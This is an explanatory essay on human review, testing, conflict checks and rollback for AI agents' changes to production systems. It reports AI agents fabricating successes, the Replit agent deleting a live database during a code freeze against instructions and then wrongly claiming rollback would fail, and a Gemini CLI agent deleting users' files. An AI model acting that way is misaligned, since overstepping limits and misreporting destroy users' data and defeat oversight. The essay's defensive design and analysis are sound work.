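The reviewer must decide whether to apply the change despite the untested assumptions. If the accounts department is closing its books tonight, the administrator can postpone the change or ask the agent to test the month-end run first. Someone may also prefer to correct the three orders and keep the newer library.

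Agents sometimes fabricate successes, so the program that built the clean copy should fill in the difference and the test results, while the agent can write the explanation. The reviewer still has to read it all, but Claude Code's users refuse 39% of plans and only 3% of single actions, which gives some reason to expect that people will engage with a request like this.

### When production changes after the test

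The test shows that the repair worked on the server as it was at 9 a.m. Suppose a colleague installs version 2.3 of the table library at noon to close a security hole. If the deployment program applies the recipe at 5 p.m., it will remove the security fix without anyone noticing.

The longer a change waits for review, the more likely it is that somebody will alter the relevant software in the meantime. If such alterations happen at random times, once every ten days on average, the chance of one is about 0.1% during a 15-minute review, 6% during a 16-hour wait, and 39% during a five-day wait.

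The remedy is to compare three versions of everything that has changed: the state when the trials began, the current state and the proposed state.

| Item | At the start | Now | Proposed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet library | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | No conflict |
| Table library | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | Conflict |
| Mail server address | Old | New | Old | Keep the new address |

Without the starting state, the deployment program could not distinguish these cases. It would find that the copy has an older table library and a different mail address, and it might treat both as part of the repair. The starting state shows that the agent never changed the address and that two people have now changed the table library in different ways.

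A single conflict should stop the deployment program from applying any of the recipe. Installing only the spreadsheet library, for example, would leave the server running a combination that nobody had tested. The agent should instead make a new copy of the current server and test the repair again, which takes a few minutes. If the recipe changes as a result, it needs a new approval.

Changes can also interfere with each other without touching the same item. The recipe doesn't specify a Python version, but the old spreadsheet library may not run on a version that somebody installed at noon. The test is therefore worth repeating after any software change, even if the comparison finds no conflict. The last comparison has to come after the approval, and the deployment program should block other changes until it finishes.

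A busy database needs a looser rule, because new orders arrive all the time and an exact comparison would always fail. The deployment program can compare the structure of the tables and check only the facts the repair depends on.

### Comparing and testing in Aegis OS

*Aegis OS* describes a system that applies this comparison to source code. Each agent edits its own copy of a project. When an agent asks to commit, the system compares three versions of every file the agent changed: the one the agent started from, the one now in the project and the agent's own. If nobody else has changed the file, the agent's version can be committed. If somebody else has changed different lines, the system combines the two sets of edits. If somebody else has changed the same lines in an incompatible way, the system rejects the entire commit and reports the conflicting lines to the agent.

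An operator can also specify a command, such as a compiler check, that must succeed on the combined files before any of them reach the project. In one experiment, one agent renamed a function at the top of a file while another added a call to the old name near the bottom. The edits were on different lines, so they combined without a conflict, but the program no longer compiled. The check stopped the commit in all ten trials. The system also caught all ten conflicts between edits to the same line, and when one of the two files in a commit had a conflict, it applied neither.

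Asking for approval at each commit instead of each change interrupts the reviewer less often. In 50 scripted tasks, it reduced the number of approvals from 860 to 50. The reviewer can instead approve all commits for an hour, which reduced the total to one, but the other 49 commits reached the project without a review. Build scripts and other files that can run automatically still need their own approval.

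These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. The work is a preprint by a single author, who built both the system and its tests. Each conflict experiment repeated one pattern ten times. The author also applied the approval rules to logs of 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions. Approval at each commit would have cut approval requests from 14,974 to 1,397, but all the sessions came from one organization.

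The final check is also limited to the errors its command can detect. A compiler would accept a report program that added up the orders incorrectly, so the command for the report job should run the full test from the packet.

### Pull requests

Programmers already follow much of this procedure when they use pull requests, as with GitHub's Copilot agent. Claude Code users work similarly. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe has agents build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and that its engineers receive finished pull requests. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, research agents work overnight and return pull requests by morning.

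A pull request shows which lines changed and has space for an explanation and test results. The version control system also blocks merges with conflicting edits to the same lines. But the tests may have run before somebody else's change was merged, so the project should require them to pass again on the combined code. The agent also has to describe its failed trials, because the list of changed lines normally contains only the final version.

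For the report job, the pull request would change two lines in the list of packages. Merging it changes the project's files, but the server stays the same until somebody deploys the new version. If a colleague has installed a library on the server by hand, the project's files won't show it, so the deployment program has to compare the recipe with the server itself.

When more agents work without interruption, people can also have more to review. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Teams that adopt auto mode may differ from other teams in other ways, so it may not be the cause of the increase.

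### A deleted production database

Pull requests don't protect a database that the agent can change directly. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software companies, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a platform where people create and publish software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is allowed to make changes. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records about executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

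Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr's account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But these were only instructions in a conversation, and the platform did not enforce them. Lemkin also had not realized that the preview he was working on shared a database with the live application, so a command that would have been harmless in a separate copy destroyed real data.

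The agent then told Lemkin that rollback would not work. He tried to recover the data anyway and succeeded. An operator should find out how to restore a database before an agent starts work, and should not rely on what the agent says can be recovered.

On 20 July, two days after Lemkin's post, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted that the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically (SFist, 2025). Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the feature as a beta version. Masad also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent could only plan.

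Replit now uses a procedure close to the one above. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can change the development database but can only read the production one. When the user publishes an update, Replit flags table changes that could delete data. The user can then try the application on a temporary copy of the production database with the changes already made, and Replit alters the real database only after the user approves.

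That temporary copy matters because a development database often contains only a few test records. Adding a required column without a default value works on an empty table but can fail on one that has rows. If the user renames a column without confirming that it is a rename, Replit drops the old column's data, which wouldn't matter in a development database of dummy records.

The separation still has gaps. Publishing does not copy triggers, which are commands that the database runs automatically when data changes, so an application that relies on one could work in development and fail in production. Replit still explains how to check for an older setup in which both environments share a database. SaaStr also considered code freezes an unsolved problem and doubted that the planning-only mode would enforce them.

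### Holding outside effects until the end

Separate databases don't help with an email or a payment, which takes effect as soon as it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds these actions back and checks everything the agent did in a task as one transaction. File changes go into a private view, and outside requests wait in an outbox. If the transaction passes the check and has any approval it needs, the system applies the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

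Checking actions together can reveal harm that checking each one separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the team. Each step is reasonable on its own, but the message may expose the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can block the message before anyone receives it.

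Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that they had designed to cause harm. Without protection, all 45 did. Defences modelled on existing ones prevented the harm in 14 workflows, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The workflows covered the kinds of harm that Cordon tracks, so this result gives little indication of how often it would miss harm in ordinary work.

The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with Cordon and every request approved, an increase of 22.7%. The longer time includes the wait for approval, but the approvals followed preset rules, and Chen and colleagues describe no human reviewers. Judging by their figures, each simulated approval took about 12 or 13 seconds. If a person had taken the five minutes assumed for the report job, the average workflow would have lasted more than five minutes.

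Cordon's rollback was fast and complete in a small test. Across 15 trials of scripted failures, it restored the earlier state in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the work could continue every time. Git's reset command typically left 73 differences behind, and the work could not continue in any trial. When Git also deleted untracked files, 12 of the 15 trials succeeded, and the other three failed because Git did not restore file permissions.

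For the report job, Cordon could hold the email to the managers until a reviewer had seen the spreadsheet. An outbox is less useful when the agent needs a reply. If the agent suspects that a payment service rejects its requests, it can't find out by holding a request back, so it needs a test version of the service.

### Watching the change and reversing it

After the deployment program installs the old libraries at 5 p.m., the report server may appear to be working for six hours only because neither affected program has run. The monitor should therefore keep running until each program has completed its normal work. For the report job, it can compare the orders in the spreadsheet with those in the database before the email goes out.

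Reversing a change can also cause damage. If a colleague installs another library at 8 p.m. and the deployment program then restores a snapshot from before 5 p.m., the colleague's work disappears. A reversal needs the same three-way comparison as the original change, and it should undo only what the recipe changed.

Undoing an agent's changes has already gone wrong for real users. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

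Hapuarachchi looked for public evidence of eight ways of recovering from failures in 50 systems, of which 38 were coding agents or other agent software and 12 were research systems. Sandboxes and human approval each appeared in 37 of the 38. Almost none of the 38 could reverse an effect already committed in an outside system, for example by cancelling an order. Only two had anything similar, and both just cleaned up after their own software when a later step failed. Researchers had evaluated such reversals in three research systems, but Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using them in real work.

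The 38 systems yielded 128 reports of people using a recovery feature. Users fully recovered in 19 and partly recovered in 54, while 45 attempts failed and ten had unclear results. Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports. Human approval led to a full recovery in seven of 22 reports and failed in nine. In one report, a user chose "allow always" for a stuck package installation in Google's Gemini CLI, and the agent then deleted files from the user's home folders.

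These numbers don't measure how often recovery fails, because most of the reports come from pages where people go to describe problems. Language models also did the initial grading, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Still, the reports are a good reason to test a reversal before approving a change that relies on it. Logs had the best record, with a full recovery in seven of 25 reports and no failures, because they helped people find out what had happened and repair it. The review packet should therefore link to the full log of the trials.

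### Whether a person should review the result

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that most changes no longer need a human reviewer. He begins with older research on programmers who review each other's work. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft hoped to find defects but mostly commented on style, made small improvements and asked questions. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, concluded that review rarely catches deep errors and is more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

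Human approval also takes a lot of time. According to Monperrus, developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and the first useful response often takes more than a day. Agents add to this work because they produce code faster than people can read it. He expects reviewers to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of safety. He proposes having independent agents review the code and bringing in a person only when an agent is uncertain or the change exceeds a set level of risk.

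Monperrus did not run an experiment, and the research he cites is better evidence that people are weak reviewers than that agents are good ones. Much of his case for agents rests on SWE-bench, where an agent receives a description of a bug and existing tests check its repair. A reviewer, by contrast, has to notice a problem that nobody has described and that the tests may not cover.

Monperrus acknowledges that an agent reviewing code may overlook the same mistakes that a similar model makes when writing it, and that nobody has a complete defence against instructions hidden in the code under review. He suggests using several different agents and requiring them to agree. Three reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent, but still 10% if they all missed the same faults. Nobody should assume the misses are independent without testing the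 reviewers on known faults.

The value of a human review depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose one tested repair in 50 would still do harm, and a person who spends 15 minutes on the packet catches 30% of those. The review is worth the time if the average harm exceeds about 42 hours of lost work. If automated reviewers have already removed nine out of ten harmful repairs, the threshold rises to about 417 hours. This supports Monperrus's position on small changes that are easy to reverse, but the harm from a bad change to the orders database could easily exceed that threshold.

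Monperrus would keep human review for decisions with long-lasting consequences, security-critical parts of regulated systems, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The report job shows why that last exception is hard to apply. Its repair changes a library's version, which Monperrus counts as a routine change that agents can approve. But whether the repair is safe tonight depends on what the accounts department is doing, and an agent that doesn't know about the month-end deadline has no reason to doubt that it is safe. The operator should decide in advance which changes go to a person, based on what they could affect. For example, a rule that the server's administrator must review every change to a library shared with the invoicing program would cover this repair.
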